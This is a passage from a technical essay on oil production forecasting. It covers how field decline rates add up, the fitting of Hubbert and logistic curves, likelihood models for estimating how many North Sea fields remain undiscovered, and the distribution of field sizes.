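Real decline rates vary enough for the effect to matter. The IEA's average decline rates are 2.7% a year for supergiant fields and 11.6% for small fields. If half of a region's output declined at each rate, the total would start with a b of about 0.39. Höök, Hirsch and Aleklett (2009), in *Giant oil field decline rates and their influence on world oil production*, found large differences even among giant fields, both between land and offshore fields and between OPEC and non-OPEC fields.

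The gamma distribution is still an idealisation because it includes some fields with decline rates arbitrarily close to zero, and these supply most of the distant tail. A real region has a slowest-declining field, and its operator will shut it down once it is no longer profitable.

### How much depends on the choice of curve

The forecast in the two-field example falls 16% short of actual production because it uses an exponential. A forecaster at year 5 who knew only the total could still use an exponential, but with the decline rate at year 5 (9.8%) instead of the average over the first five years. Or they could use a hyperbolic curve with a b of 0.51, which also matches how quickly the decline rate is falling at year 5.

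| Forecast made at year 5 | Years 5 to 20 | All production after year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential through years 0 and 5 | 836 | 1,031 |
| Exponential at year 5's decline rate | 900 | 1,169 |
| Hyperbolic, b = 0.51 | 992 | 2,381 |
| Actual sum of the two fields | 997 | 1,742 |

Over the 15 years, the hyperbolic curve comes within 0.5% of the actual sum, so a flexible curve fitted to the total can capture nearly all of the slowdown in decline that an exponential misses. But its forecast of all later production is 37% too high, because its decline rate keeps falling after the actual total's rate has settled at nearly 5%. Sorrell and Speirs report the same pattern for single fields, where exponential curves tend to underestimate the recoverable total and harmonic curves to overestimate it.

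The example makes the hyperbolic curve look better than it would in practice, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the exact decline rate at year 5 and how fast that rate is changing. Real production records are noisy, and five years of data may not be enough to tell a hyperbolic curve from an exponential. Separate records for the two fields help because they show that one is declining four times as fast as the other, while the total at year 5 shows only a modest slowdown.

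### When fields start declining one after another

So far every field has been in decline from the start. If some are still on their plateaus, or if their own decline rates are changing, the equation for the total needs another term:

dD/dt = −V + (w₁ dD₁/dt + w₂ dD₂/dt + …)

The new term is positive when fields' decline rates rise. When a field leaves its plateau, its decline rate quickly goes from zero to perhaps 10%, which raises the region's average.

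Suppose a region has ten fields, each producing 10 units a year. One starts to decline immediately, and another starts each year until all ten are declining. Once a field starts to decline, its output falls continuously at 10% a year. At first the total declines at only 1% a year, because the other nine fields are still producing at a constant rate. By year 5 the total is declining at about 5% a year, and from year 9 at 10%.

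An exponential drawn through the total at years 0 and 5 has a decline rate of 2.7%. It predicts 1,079 units for years 5 to 20, but the fields produce 753, so the forecast is 43% too high. Output still shifts towards the fields on their plateaus, but this averaging effect never lowers the total's decline rate by more than a quarter of a percentage point a year. Each field that starts to decline raises the rate by about one point.

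A region's decline may therefore steepen for some years after the peak, as its main fields come off their plateaus one by one, and slow later, once long-lived fields dominate. An aggregate curve fitted in the first period will tend to be too high, and one fitted in the second too low. Giant fields affect this timing most because they supply so much of the output. Fiévet and colleagues could not start their back-tests before 2008 because too many of the giant fields had not been declining for long enough.

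The same issue arises in world forecasts. Brandt discusses a 2000 projection by analysts at the US Energy Information Administration. They let world output grow by 2% a year until remaining resources equalled ten years of production, then had it fall by 10% a year to keep that ratio constant. This produces a very sharp peak. Brandt then divides the same volume of oil among ten regions of different sizes and applies the same rule to each. If the regions reach the threshold at different dates, their total can't peak as sharply, because some are still growing while others decline. The total can't fall at 10% a year until the last region has peaked.

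Brandt concludes that decline rates are generally highest for single fields and lower for larger areas. In an earlier study, he found a median decline of 2.6% a year across 74 regions past their peak. Sorrell and Speirs report that weighting the regions by production lowers the average from 4.1% to 1.9%, which suggests that the larger regions declined more slowly. Averaging does not explain all of this difference, because large regions also keep bringing new fields into production.

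### Should the total form a bell curve?

Hubbert's followers expect total production to follow a symmetrical curve, even though output from individual fields rises quickly and declines slowly. Oil & Gas Journal's *World oil supply* justifies this with the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. By this argument, many lopsided field curves should add up to a symmetrical one. The journal's guide to the Hubbert curve gives Illinois as an example of a place with too few fields for this to work.

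Brandt explains the central limit theorem with dice. A single die is equally likely to land on any number from 1 to 6, but the sum of five dice clusters around the middle of its range, because more combinations produce a total near the middle than an extreme one. This works because the dice are independent. Oil fields are not, because producers in one region share pipelines, refineries and regulations, and producers everywhere respond to events such as the oil crises of the 1970s. Adding fields together still smooths out some of their differences, but in Brandt's view, the history of world production differs so much from a normal curve that it is very unlikely to be the sum of tens of thousands of independent fields.

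Independence would not be enough to make the argument work, because the theorem applies to sums of random numbers, and a forecaster adds production curves. If any number of fields start declining on the same day at the same exponential rate, their total also declines exponentially.

The central limit theorem describes the distribution of a sum of random numbers, such as the date on which a barrel reaches the surface. That date is the field's discovery date, plus the years it took to develop the field, plus the years the barrel then waited to be produced. A region's production curve is the distribution of these dates over all its barrels. But the sum has only three parts, however many fields there are, and that is too few to guarantee a bell curve. If discoveries are spread over a much longer period than the two delays, the production curve will look like a delayed and blurred version of the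 discovery curve. More fields make the curve smoother, but its underlying shape still depends on when people found the oil and how quickly they produced it.

*World oil supply* also describes the symmetrical production curve as a reflection of discovery after a time lag. For the United States without Alaska and Hawaii, it compares production with smoothed discoveries shifted by 35 years. This explanation still needs a reason for discoveries to form a bell curve. Brandt reports one reason, from Rehrl and Friedrich in 2006. Explorers learn about the geology from each discovery, so they find oil at a rate proportional to what they have already found. Each discovery also leaves less to find, so the rate is proportional to the remainder as well. Multiplying the two gives the logistic equation, with discoveries in place of production. Rehrl and Friedrich acknowledge that simplicity is their only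 justification for making both relationships strictly proportional. Even if discoveries did follow a logistic curve, political and economic constraints could give production a different shape.

Other researchers have started from individual fields. Michel (2011), in *Oil production*, builds a probabilistic model of a basin from the distribution of field sizes and the process by which fields start producing. The size distribution strongly affects the shape of the basin's total production curve, and Michel uses the model's behaviour for large numbers of fields to choose curves to fit to real production. *Oil production models with normal rate curves* works out conditions under which the total production curve is approximately normal. Results like these can justify using a bell curve, but a forecaster has to check that each region meets the conditions.

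The historical evidence for bell curves is mixed. In his earlier study Brandt fitted six simple curves to the production histories of 139 regions, ranging from US states to groups of countries, and compared them using a measure of fit that penalises extra adjustable constants. When he allowed only symmetrical curves, the normal curve fitted best in 59 regions, while a straight-line rise and fall fitted best in 26 and an exponential rise and fall in another 26. When he also allowed lopsided curves, the most successful of these was an exponential with different rates of rise and decline, which fitted best in 25 regions, followed by the lopsided normal curve in 14. Only 16 regions departed significantly from all six shapes.

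Brandt also found that output rose faster than it fell in 67 of the 74 regions past their peak. The average rates, weighted by production, were about 6% a year for the rise and about 2% for the decline. He cites Renshaw's 1981 explanation that if a region's oil consists of several resources of increasing difficulty, each with its own production cycle, adding the cycles together usually slows the overall decline.

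The choice of a bell curve matters a great deal after the peak, because its decline rate always increases. For the logistic curve, the decline rate is

D = r(2P/K − 1)

where P is cumulative production, K is the ultimate total and r is the growth rate. With r at 6%, the decline rate is zero at the peak, 3% when three-quarters of the oil is gone, and 4.8% when nine-tenths is gone. It then approaches 6%. A normal curve is steeper still in the long run, since its decline rate rises by the same amount every year without limit. Neither curve can represent a decline that slows down, which is what a group of exponential fields with different rates must produce.

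### How uncertain a fitted total is

A curve's good fit to past production is weak evidence that it predicts future production correctly. In 1962 Moore fitted a Gompertz curve to the US production record that Hubbert had used. The Gompertz is S-shaped like the logistic, but its output peaks when about 37% of the ultimate total has been produced, so production falls more slowly than it rose. It fitted about as well as the logistic and gave an ultimate total almost twice as large. Ryan pointed out in 1966 that the good fits were hardly surprising. Cumulative production never falls, and almost any S-shaped curve with three adjustable constants can follow it closely.

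Sorrell and Speirs tested how stable such estimates are, using records up to 2007 from ten oil-producing regions, which they left unnamed for confidentiality. They first used Hubbert's straight-line method to estimate each region's ultimate total from its production record. The estimates stayed reasonably consistent as production continued in only four regions. In Region B, the points formed three successive lines, which implied ultimate totals equal to 14%, 67% and 559% of what the region had actually produced by 2007. Production there had still not peaked in 2007.

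Nine of the regions also had separate records for onshore and offshore production, which allowed a comparison between a line fitted to the whole region and the sum of two separate fits. The table gives both estimates as a percentage of the oil the region had produced by 2007.

| Region | Fit to the whole region | Onshore and offshore fits added |
|---|---|---|
| B | 559% | 262% |
| C | 210% | 192% |
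| D | 119% | 132% |
| E | 403% | 495% |
| F | 124% | 119% |
| G | 258% | 252% |
| H | 124% | 108% |
| I | 175% | 201% |
| J | 124% | 170% |

The sum of the estimates for a region's two parts is higher than the aggregate estimate in four regions and lower in five, so adding up separate forecasts does not necessarily raise the total. This doesn't test the two-field result, because the curves are all logistic and splitting a region in two disaggregates it much less than separating its fields.

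Sorrell and Speirs then fitted both logistic and Gompertz curves to cumulative discoveries in all ten regions. In region D, each curve accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the data, but the Gompertz estimate of the ultimate total was a third higher. In region B, the logistic curve put the total at 157% of the oil discovered by 2007 and the Gompertz curve put it at 519%, with almost no difference in fit. The Gompertz estimate was higher in every region. In five regions, all apparently at a late stage of exploration, the two estimates differed by no more than 10% of past discoveries. But the logistic estimates for those five regions were 1% to 7% below the amount already discovered.

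Most of these errors would make a forecast too low. *Using growth curves to forecast regional resource recovery* concludes that curve fitting tends to underestimate recoverable resources and that its uncertainty is wider than people commonly assume. Some fits are too high instead, especially early in a region's history. Brandt cites a logistic fit to world production before 1970 that gave an ultimate total of 2,570 trillion barrels, roughly a thousand times the usual geological estimates. Output was still growing almost exponentially, so the data contained hardly any information about the limit.

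### What the North Sea comparison measured

Fiévet and colleagues compared their method with a single aggregate curve for each country. They describe the curve as Hubbert-based but don't report its fitted constants. UK production peaked twice, and a curve with one peak couldn't fit the whole record, so they fitted it only to the decline after the second peak.

If the curve was a logistic, its decline rate had to keep rising throughout the forecast. That would help explain why the forecast for existing fields alone was higher than the curve, which is otherwise a little surprising. A country's past output includes fields that started up along the way, which made the total decline more slowly than the older fields did. Extending the total at its past rate of decline would implicitly assume that new fields keep starting up, and for that reason alone should give a higher forecast than one for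 existing fields only.

Unlike the aggregate curve, the field-by-field projections also used official recovery estimates for irregular fields and corrections from each regular field's back-tests. Either could have raised or lowered the sum for reasons unrelated to adding up different decline rates.

The gaps of 45% for Norway and 66% for the UK therefore combine the effects of adding many separate declines, the shape of the aggregate curve, the extra information about the fields, and the allowance for later fields. Fiévet and colleagues don't report how much each one contributes. A forecaster could start to separate them by fitting a stretched exponential, the formula they used for the fields, to each country's total decline. Unlike a logistic, it can follow a total whose decline is slowing, because its decline rate can fall over time. If its forecast came close to the sum of the existing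 fields, the choice of curve would account for most of the gap not due to later fields, and a forecaster could have closed that much of it without any field data.

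## Estimating how many fields remain undiscovered

Fiévet and colleagues estimated how many later fields to simulate by fitting one logistic curve to the number of dwarfs discovered over time and another to the number of giants. Each curve's upper limit, K, is an estimate of the total number of fields of that size that explorers will ever find.

The data constrained the curve well for Norway's giant fields, because discoveries of them had almost stopped. The number of dwarf fields discovered was still rising, so a wide range of final totals fitted the data equally well.

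### Why a rising count cannot fix the total

The limit has hardly any effect on the early part of a logistic curve. Suppose explorers had found 4 fields at the start of a record and 24 fields 20 years later. Curves with very different final totals can pass through both points if their growth rates differ a little:

| Final total | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
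| 60 | 4 | 10.7 | 24 | 40.2 | 51.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 10.3 | 24 | 46.5 | 70.5 |
| 300 | 4 | 9.9 | 24 | 54.2 | 107.6 |

During the first 20 years, the curves differ by at most about one field, a gap that chance in exploration could easily produce. By year 40, they differ by up to 56 fields.

Goodness of fit also does little to narrow estimates of the total in barrels. Sorrell and Speirs cite a 2004 test by Cavallo, who recreated Hubbert's 1956 data and fitted logistic curves with ultimate totals ranging from 150 to 600 billion barrels. Across that range, R² varied only from 0.9946 to 0.9991.

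The fits for Norway and the UK were also highly sensitive to the boundary between dwarfs and giants. Fiévet and colleagues wanted as many giants as possible, so they set the boundary as low as they could while keeping recent discoveries out of the giant class. Their finding that explorers have already found most of the giants is therefore weaker than it seems, because they chose the boundary partly to produce it.

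A count of discoveries ignores how big each one was. Sizes, taken in order of discovery, say more about what is left.

### Why large fields tend to come first

A well drilled at random is more likely to hit a field with a larger area. In 1958 J. J. Arps, who had earlier classified the decline curves, and T. G. Roberts used this to estimate how many fields remained in part of the Denver-Julesburg basin in Colorado. Sorrell and Speirs consider the area an excellent candidate for statistical analysis because its geology was uniform, companies could explore all of it, and 5,035 exploratory wells had helped find 338 oil fields in its 5.7 million acres.

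Arps and Roberts sorted the fields into size classes. They assumed that a new exploratory well's chance of finding a field in a given class is proportional to the number of such fields still undiscovered and to their average area. The number found after w wells is then

F(w) = F∞(1 − e^(−cAw/B))

F∞ is the total number of fields in that class, A is their average area and B is the area of the basin. The constant c measures how much better explorers do than random drilling, for which c = 1. Arps and Roberts put it at 2.75. By this formula, 5,035 wells in that basin would find 91% of the fields covering 1,000 acres but only 22% of those covering 100 acres. Twenty discoveries in the smaller class would therefore imply that about 93 fields of that size exist.

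The US Geological Survey later adopted versions of this model. Its forecast for the Gulf of Mexico was only 9% too low for the number of discoveries, but as much as 50% too low for their volume, mainly because companies kept raising their estimates of the size of fields they had already found. Those estimates nearly doubled on average between 1977 and 1988.

The Arps-Roberts model needs a drilling record and treats each size class separately. The model in *A Probabilistic Model of Oil and Gas Discovery* (Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt, 1975) does neither. It assumes that oil pool sizes follow a lognormal distribution, with many small pools and a few very large ones. It also assumes that a pool's chance of being discovered next equals its size divided by the combined size of all undiscovered pools. Statisticians call this sampling without replacement, because explorers can find each pool only once.

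Kaufman and colleagues simulated the process 1,000 times for populations of different sizes. With 100 pools, the first discovery was on average more than 12 times as large as the average pool, and only the first 20 discoveries tended to be above average. With 1,200 pools, sizes fell far more slowly from one discovery to the next. But when they plotted average size against the ratio of found to unfound pools, the curves for all the populations were almost identical.

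The order in which fields are discovered therefore helps us estimate how many there are. The faster successive finds shrink, the smaller the population probably is and the fewer fields probably remain.

### Smith's likelihood

Smith (1979), in *A probabilistic model of oil discovery*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1980, developed a simpler version, and Fiévet and colleagues used it to estimate the number of dwarfs and giants. It groups the fields into size classes and makes no assumption about how many belong in each. The symbols are:

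- N is the number of discoveries so far, and i is a discovery's place in the order, from 1 to N.
- J is the number of size classes, and j is any one of them.
- Sⱼ is the size of a field in class j.
- nⱼ is the number of fields in class j before exploration began, which is what the forecaster wants to know.
- mᵢⱼ is the number of fields in class j that explorers found before discovery i.

The probability that discovery i belongs to class j is

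pᵢ(j) = (nⱼ − mᵢⱼ)Sⱼ / Σₖ(nₖ − mᵢₖ)Sₖ

The top line is the combined size of the undiscovered fields in class j. The bottom line adds up the same quantity over all J classes, with k standing for each class in turn. The likelihood L of the whole sequence is the product of these probabilities:

L = ∏ pᵢ(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the class of discovery i, and ∏ is the product over all N discoveries. The forecaster searches for the values of nⱼ that make the observed sequence most probable.

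For example, suppose a region has two fields of size 100 and an unknown number n of size 10, and explorers find a large field, then a small one, then the other large one. The undiscovered fields have a combined size of 200 + 10n, so the chance of finding a large one first is 200/(200 + 10n). One large field and n small ones then remain, so the chance of finding a small one next is 10n/(100 + 10n). The chance that the third find is large is 100/(90 + 10n). With n = 6, the three probabilities are 0.769, 0.375 and 0.667, and their product is 0.192.

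| Number of small fields, n | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0.192 | 0.162 | 0.077 | 0.040 |

Explorers would be unlikely to find a small field before the second large one if there were very few small fields, and unlikely to find both large fields in three attempts if there were very many. The likelihood peaks at n = 6, but n = 3 and n = 12 fit nearly as well, and even n = 50 has about a fifth of the peak likelihood.

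The estimate depends heavily on the order of discovery. If explorers had found the same three fields in the order large, large, small, the most likely n would be 1, so no fields would remain undiscovered. If they had found the small field first, the most likely n would be 7.

The method has a mixed record. Smith applied it to 99 North Sea discoveries from 1967 to 1976, grouped into seven size classes, and estimated that the region would ultimately yield 43 billion barrels of oil and gas. That was evidently too low. The Norwegian shelf alone has produced about 57 billion barrels of oil equivalent, although this includes waters north of the North Sea. A related model did much better in western Canada's Leduc play, a group of fields and prospects with a common geological history. Barouch and Kaufman used the play's first 15 discoveries to forecast later ones, and the combined size of the 16th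 through 43rd was within 7% of the forecast.

### The estimates for Norway and the UK

Fiévet and colleagues used two size classes and calculated the likelihood of each possible total in a large grid. They then divided each likelihood by the sum of all of them so that the results could serve as probabilities.

| | Found | Estimated total | Implied remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, dwarfs | 24 | 88.4 ± 10.0 | 64 |
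| Norway, giants | 52 | 56.4 ± 1.6 | 4 |
| UK, dwarfs | 162 | 208 ± 11 | 46 |
| UK, giants | 99 | 100 ± 0.4 | 1 |

Most of the expected discoveries are therefore dwarf fields. The authors think the remaining UK giant is probably a field that has been discovered but is not yet in decline. For Norway, they mention up to two more giants, which is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of about four.

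Some of the error margins look too narrow. If each of Norway's 88 dwarfs had the same 27% chance of being found by now, luck alone would make the number found vary by about 4. Dividing that by 27% gives an uncertainty of about 15 in the estimated total, even if the 27% were known exactly, but the study reports 10. Similarly, if each of 100 UK giants had a 99% chance of discovery, the number still missing would typically vary by about 1, rather than the reported 0.4.

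A result by Gordon, discussed in Kaufman (1992), *Statistical Issues in the Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources*, gives another way to check the table. Gordon showed that this kind of sampling is equivalent to giving each field its own random waiting time, with shorter waits for larger fields. The undiscovered share of fields of a given size then falls exponentially, at a rate proportional to that size. If giants are r times as large as dwarfs, the undiscovered share of giants equals the undiscovered share of dwarfs raised to the power r.

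In Norway, an estimated 73% of the dwarfs and 8% of the giants are undiscovered, which implies r is about 8. In the UK, the estimates are 22% and 1%, which implies r is only about 3. Fiévet and colleagues don't give the sizes they used for the two classes, but 3 seems low, given how large the UK's early fields were. If r were 8 in the UK too, practically no giants would be left. One field is too few to prove much, but the UK estimate of one remaining giant doesn't obviously follow from the model.

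### Does the cap on the search matter?

The study capped the grid of possible totals in each class at twice the most likely number. In the three-field example, the cap is n = 12, which gives an average of 6.8 small fields. A cap of 24 would raise the average to 11.5. Without a cap, there is no finite average because the likelihood falls too slowly as n increases.

The cap probably does little harm in the actual study. Each large field discovered makes a huge population of small ones less plausible, and Norway has 52 such discoveries instead of two. The cap on Norwegian dwarfs should be near 176, which is more than five standard deviations above the estimate even with the wider margin.

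Dividing the likelihoods by their sum also treats every total below the cap as equally likely before considering the discoveries. A forecaster can instead choose a starting distribution explicitly. *Supplementary Derivations for Section 3* (Tarach, 2023), which accompanies a bottom-up forecast for Norway and the Gulf of Mexico, starts from a Poisson distribution for the total number of fields and updates it with the discoveries.

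### Fields of unequal size in one class

Using only two classes is a more serious simplification. The likelihood gives a field of 60 million barrels the same chance of discovery as one of 2 billion, because both are giants. But explorers tend to find the larger fields in each class first, so the remaining fields are harder to find than the average for their class.

Suppose a class contains 50 fields of 40 million barrels and 50 of 10 million. By the time explorers have found 80% of the larger fields, they will have found only 33% of the smaller ones, for a total of 57 fields. A forecaster who gave all 100 fields the average size of 25 million barrels would expect explorers to have found 63% of the class. The forecaster would then estimate from the 57 discoveries that about 33 fields remained, when the true number is 43. Using the average size of the fields found so far would make the estimate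 lower still, because that average is above 25 million barrels.

More classes would reduce this error, but each would contain fewer discoveries and add another unknown. In *Estimating The Future Supply of Shale Oil*, Smith (2017) assumes a lognormal distribution, which lets him use many classes while estimating only three numbers: the total number of drilling sites and the two constants that describe the distribution.

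The study also sorts fields by how much they have produced so far, so a large field that started recently counts as a dwarf. Johan Sverdrup, a very large Norwegian field still awaiting development in 2014, could not count as a giant. In the three-field example, if the last large field had only just started producing, the recorded order would be large, small, small. For a forecaster who believed there was only one large field, the most likely n would then be 2, with nothing left to discover. Sorting fields by estimates of their ultimately recoverable resources would avoid this problem, although such estimates tend to grow over time, as they did in the Gulf of Mexico.

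Companies may already have found some of the dwarf fields counted as undiscovered. Fiévet and colleagues note that companies often found small fields long ago and postponed production because it wasn't profitable. If the count includes only fields that have produced, the order in which fields enter it partly reflects which ones companies chose to develop. This doesn't necessarily make a production forecast less accurate, but it weakens the argument that large fields come first because they are easier to find. *A procedure to estimate the parent population* (Schuenemeyer and Drew, 1983) also links the number of small fields that companies report to the cost of exploration and development, so the record may omit many small fields.

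### When size does not determine the order

Smith's method assumes that a field twice as large is twice as likely to be the next discovery. Kaufman describes a more flexible version in which a field's chance of being discovered next is proportional to its size raised to a power β. With β = 0, size makes no difference. As β increases, the order of discovery gets closer to strictly largest first.

The estimate in the three-field example depends heavily on β. The most likely number of small fields is 1 with β = 0 (the field explorers have already found), 2 with β = 0.5, 6 with β = 1 and about 60 with β = 2. There is no particular reason why β should be exactly 1. Explorers can't see a field's true size before drilling, and *Log-normal creaming and the likelihood of discovering additional giant petroleum fields* instead makes the chance of selection proportional to the size geologists expect.

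A forecaster can estimate β from the discoveries only if they all come from one play. Kaufman cites work by Adelman and colleagues showing that mixing several plays can badly bias the result. The 1975 paper had already limited its assumptions to fields of similar geology, and said that for a mixture it is "patently false" that prices don't affect the chance or size of a discovery. A price rise, for instance, may shift drilling towards risky areas with large fields. Norway and the UK each contain many plays, but Fiévet and colleagues applied the model to each country as a whole.

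Companies often start with plays that are shallow, accessible and open for licensing, which are not necessarily the richest. In the Michigan basin, the largest play came relatively late, after exploration and production technology had improved. A late run of large discoveries may therefore mean that a new area has opened, and is weak evidence of how many fields remain in the old ones. *Forecasting petroleum discoveries in sparsely drilled areas* (1988) tries to separate the effect of opening new areas from that of depleting old ones in Nigeria and the North Sea by mapping where wells have already been drilled.

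Better technology can hide depletion too. In the Bakken shale of North Dakota, the average initial output of new wells rose from 222 barrels a day in 2006 to 1,180 in 2014, although companies should have been using up the best sites. Smith assumed that improvements in fracking raised output by 15% a year and removed that gain from the data. In the adjusted data, the share of highly productive wells fell steadily after 2009, as the model predicts. But he had to take the 15% from outside the model and couldn't estimate it from the likelihood, because changing the rate also changes the data being fitted.

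### Creaming curves

A simpler approach plots the total volume discovered against the number of exploratory wells drilled. The result is called a creaming curve, because explorers tend to skim off the largest fields first. It rises steeply and then flattens, and the level it approaches is an estimate of the total volume that explorers will find. Plotting against wells instead of years keeps the curve from flattening just because companies stop drilling during a recession.

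Creaming curves flatten mainly because finds get smaller, since better technology has kept success rates up. Sorrell and Speirs cite Jean Laherrère's figures for the Middle East, where the average discovery after 1972 was a fifth as large as before, although the share of exploratory wells that found oil or gas rose from 24% to 33%.

Hubbert suggested that cumulative discoveries approach their limit exponentially. In the Arps-Roberts model, however, each size class of field approaches its limit at its own rate. A single exponential fitted to early discoveries will therefore tend to underestimate what is left, as it does with declining fields. Most of the underestimate comes from small fields.

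New plays cause larger errors. In the Paris basin, a creaming curve based on data up to 1986 gave an ultimate total of 15 million tonnes. Exploration then began in a second area, and by 1996 the same method gave 46 million. Laherrère handles such cases by adding several curves together, but the number of curves is often a matter of judgement. He used two for the Middle East in 2003 and four a year later.

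Recent discoveries also look smaller than they will turn out to be, because companies have had less time to revise their estimates upward. Lynch likened judging them against older fields to "comparing old orchards with newly planted saplings" and concluding that trees are getting smaller.

### Asking geologists instead

All of these methods extrapolate from past discoveries, so they can't allow for areas where nobody has drilled. Geological assessment can cover such areas. Geologists look for rocks that could have generated oil, porous rocks that could hold it and structures that could have trapped it, then judge how many fields there might be and how large. Sorrell and Speirs consider geological assessment more suitable for regions with little exploration, and extrapolation more suitable for well-explored ones.

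Forecasters can also combine the two approaches. For the 1989 US national assessment, the Geological Survey divided its territory into about 250 plays. It showed geologists how the sizes of discoveries in each play had changed from the first third of the record to the last, and asked them to judge the sizes of the undiscovered fields. The estimate of undiscovered oil was about 33% lower than the 1981 estimate, and some industry experts and state geologists objected. A review for the National Academies found that the Survey had apparently checked the underlying statistical model on only one play before using it on all of them. Kaufman suggests giving geologists a full forecast from a discovery model and letting them adjust it for evidence that the model leaves out.

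For Norway, the geological estimate is far larger than the one from the discovery record. The 64 remaining dwarfs would hold at most 3.2 billion barrels if every one reached the 50-million-barrel boundary, and only about four giants remain. The official estimate of undiscovered resources is equivalent to about 22 billion barrels. It is larger partly because it includes gas and covers northern waters where companies have drilled much less. The rest of the difference depends on whether those waters contain the large fields that geologists think they might, which we can't determine from the order of past discoveries elsewhere.

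## Small fields and the size below which they are not developed

The likelihood estimate is that Norway has about 64 undiscovered dwarfs, but a dwarf can be any size below 50 million barrels. If these fields averaged 40 million barrels, they would yield about 2.6 billion barrels in total, but at an average of 4 million they would yield a tenth of that, and companies might not develop them. A forecaster therefore needs to know the size distribution of the remaining fields and the economic cut-off, the field size below which development does not pay at given prices and costs. Past discoveries are a poor guide to the distribution because many small fields are missing from the record.

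### Why small fields are missing

Small fields are hard to see on seismic surveys, which map buried rock by recording the echoes of sound pulses. According to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration*, newer surveys with receivers on the seabed can reveal small or complex accumulations that companies had overlooked. In 2025 such surveys helped explorers find Lofn and Langemann near Sleipner, in one of the most explored parts of the Norwegian shelf. The two finds may hold 31 to 113 million barrels of oil equivalent, so even fairly large accumulations can go unnoticed for decades.

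Many discovered fields never produce. Companies made about 370 discoveries on the Norwegian shelf between 2000 and 2025. About 100 are producing, 40 have approval, and the directorate expects companies to develop another 100. It considers the remaining 130 or so unprofitable under current conditions, partly because some are too small. A list of fields compiled from production records would include only the 100 or so that are producing.

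Companies also left some uneconomic finds unreported, which, according to Schuenemeyer and Drew, led to underestimates of how many small fields were still undiscovered.

Other small fields enter the record decades after their discovery. Gaupe, in the Norwegian North Sea, began producing in 2012, 27 years after it was found in 1985. The Norwegian industry association Offshore Norge counts 83 undeveloped finds larger than 1 million standard cubic metres of oil equivalent (6.3 million barrels), of which 22 were discovered in 2010 or earlier (*Marginale funn på norsk sokkel*, 2026).

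Counts of small fields also depend on how fields are defined and recorded. Sorrell and Speirs note that Norway treats Sleipner as one field, while the UK would probably have listed a similar structure as four. Some Norwegian discoveries have also moved from one field to another. According to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Correction of historical data* (2026), the official data used to credit all of such a discovery's past production to its current field. In August 2026 the directorate reassigned that production to the field the discovery belonged to at the time of production, which changes the recorded sizes of the fields involved.

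### Lognormal or power law?

On a logarithmic scale of size, a chart of the number of known fields typically looks like a bell curve, which means that the sizes are roughly lognormal. Arps and Roberts saw this pattern in the Denver basin in 1958, and the lognormal distribution became the standard assumption during the 1960s and 1970s.

In a passage that Sorrell and Speirs quote, Arps and Roberts attributed the right side of the hump to the scarcity of large fields and the left side mainly to economics. If a well could yield less than about 30,000 barrels, the operator might never complete it, and the discovery would "escape the statistics".

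The Frio Strandplain play in Texas supports this explanation. Sorrell and Speirs reproduce its field-size distribution as it looked in 1960, 1970 and 1985. The number of large fields hardly changed, but the hump moved steadily towards smaller sizes as companies developed more small fields. If the hump had been a feature of the geology, it should have stayed roughly where it was.

*Lognormal field size distributions as a consequence of economic truncation* (1985) attributes lognormal curves of this kind to an economic filter that removes fields because of, for example, their location or depth. In *Observed oil and gas field size distributions*, Drew, Attanasi and Schuenemeyer (1988) compared offshore fields in state and federal areas and showed that differences in production cost also changed the shape of the distribution. They concluded that nobody should be confident about inferring the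 underlying distribution from the observed one.

The main alternative is a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. The number of fields larger than size S is then

N(S) = C/S^α

where C is a constant and the exponent α determines how quickly fields become more numerous as size decreases. If both axes are logarithmic, the graph of N(S) is a straight line with a slope of −α. Without its smallest fields, the 1985 Frio record follows such a line closely, with an R² of 0.97. Schuenemeyer and Drew proposed a similar pattern, in which each size class covers fields twice as large as the class below and contains fewer of them by a constant factor. For α = 1.2, that factor is 2.3.

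The order of discovery can also produce a false hump in the distribution of field sizes. Sorrell and Speirs describe a 1992 simulation by Power in which the population of fields was not lognormal and explorers tended to find the large fields first. The simulation had no economic filter, yet the discovered fields passed a test for lognormality over a wide range of drilling effort.

This weakens Quirk and Ruthrauff's argument, in *Analysis of Reserves Discovered in Petroleum Exploration*, that discovery sizes in mature plays are lognormal. Even if they are right about discoveries, the full population of fields could follow a different distribution. They also had to correct for unreliable data on non-commercial accumulations, and the two distributions differ most at the small end.

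It's also possible that small fields really are scarcer than a power law predicts. The French geologist Jean Laherrère argues that natural size distributions curve even when the data are complete, and he fits a parabola to the logarithms instead of a straight line. For the Niger delta, his curve implies about 4,400 fields larger than 1 million barrels, although he acknowledges that it could be drawn somewhat differently.

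Ivanhoe and Leckie's 1993 tally of the world's known oil fields, which Sorrell and Speirs reproduce, shows the same kind of curvature. The last column of the table below gives the exponent that would connect each row to the next.

| Size threshold, million barrels | Known fields above it | Exponent to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 42 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 370 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1,331 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 2,226 | 0.58 |
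| 25 | 3,335 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 5,463 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 12,575 | |

Under a single power law, the exponent would be the same in every row. If the slope between 500 and 100 million barrels continued down to 1 million, there would be about 52,000 fields above that size, four times as many as the tally contains. The missing fields may be undiscovered or unreported, or they may not exist, and we can't determine which from the curve alone.

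Sorrell and Speirs see no consensus on which distribution best describes field sizes, and the choice affects how much oil forecasters expect. They cite Barton and Scholz, who fitted power laws to six regions and estimated that undiscovered small fields held between 9% and 31% of the ultimately recoverable oil. A parabola would give a lower estimate, and a lognormal distribution would give the lowest of the three.

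The choice of distribution also affects estimates for large fields. The US Geological Survey used a power law with an upper limit on field size in its assessments. *Comparison of two probability distributions used to model sizes of undiscovered oil* (Attanasi and Charpentier, 2002) replaced it with a lognormal distribution, and the estimate of undiscovered oil fell by 16%. The lognormal had fewer small fields and fewer large ones, but the reduction in large fields accounted for nearly all of the lost volume.

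### What the North Sea exponents imply

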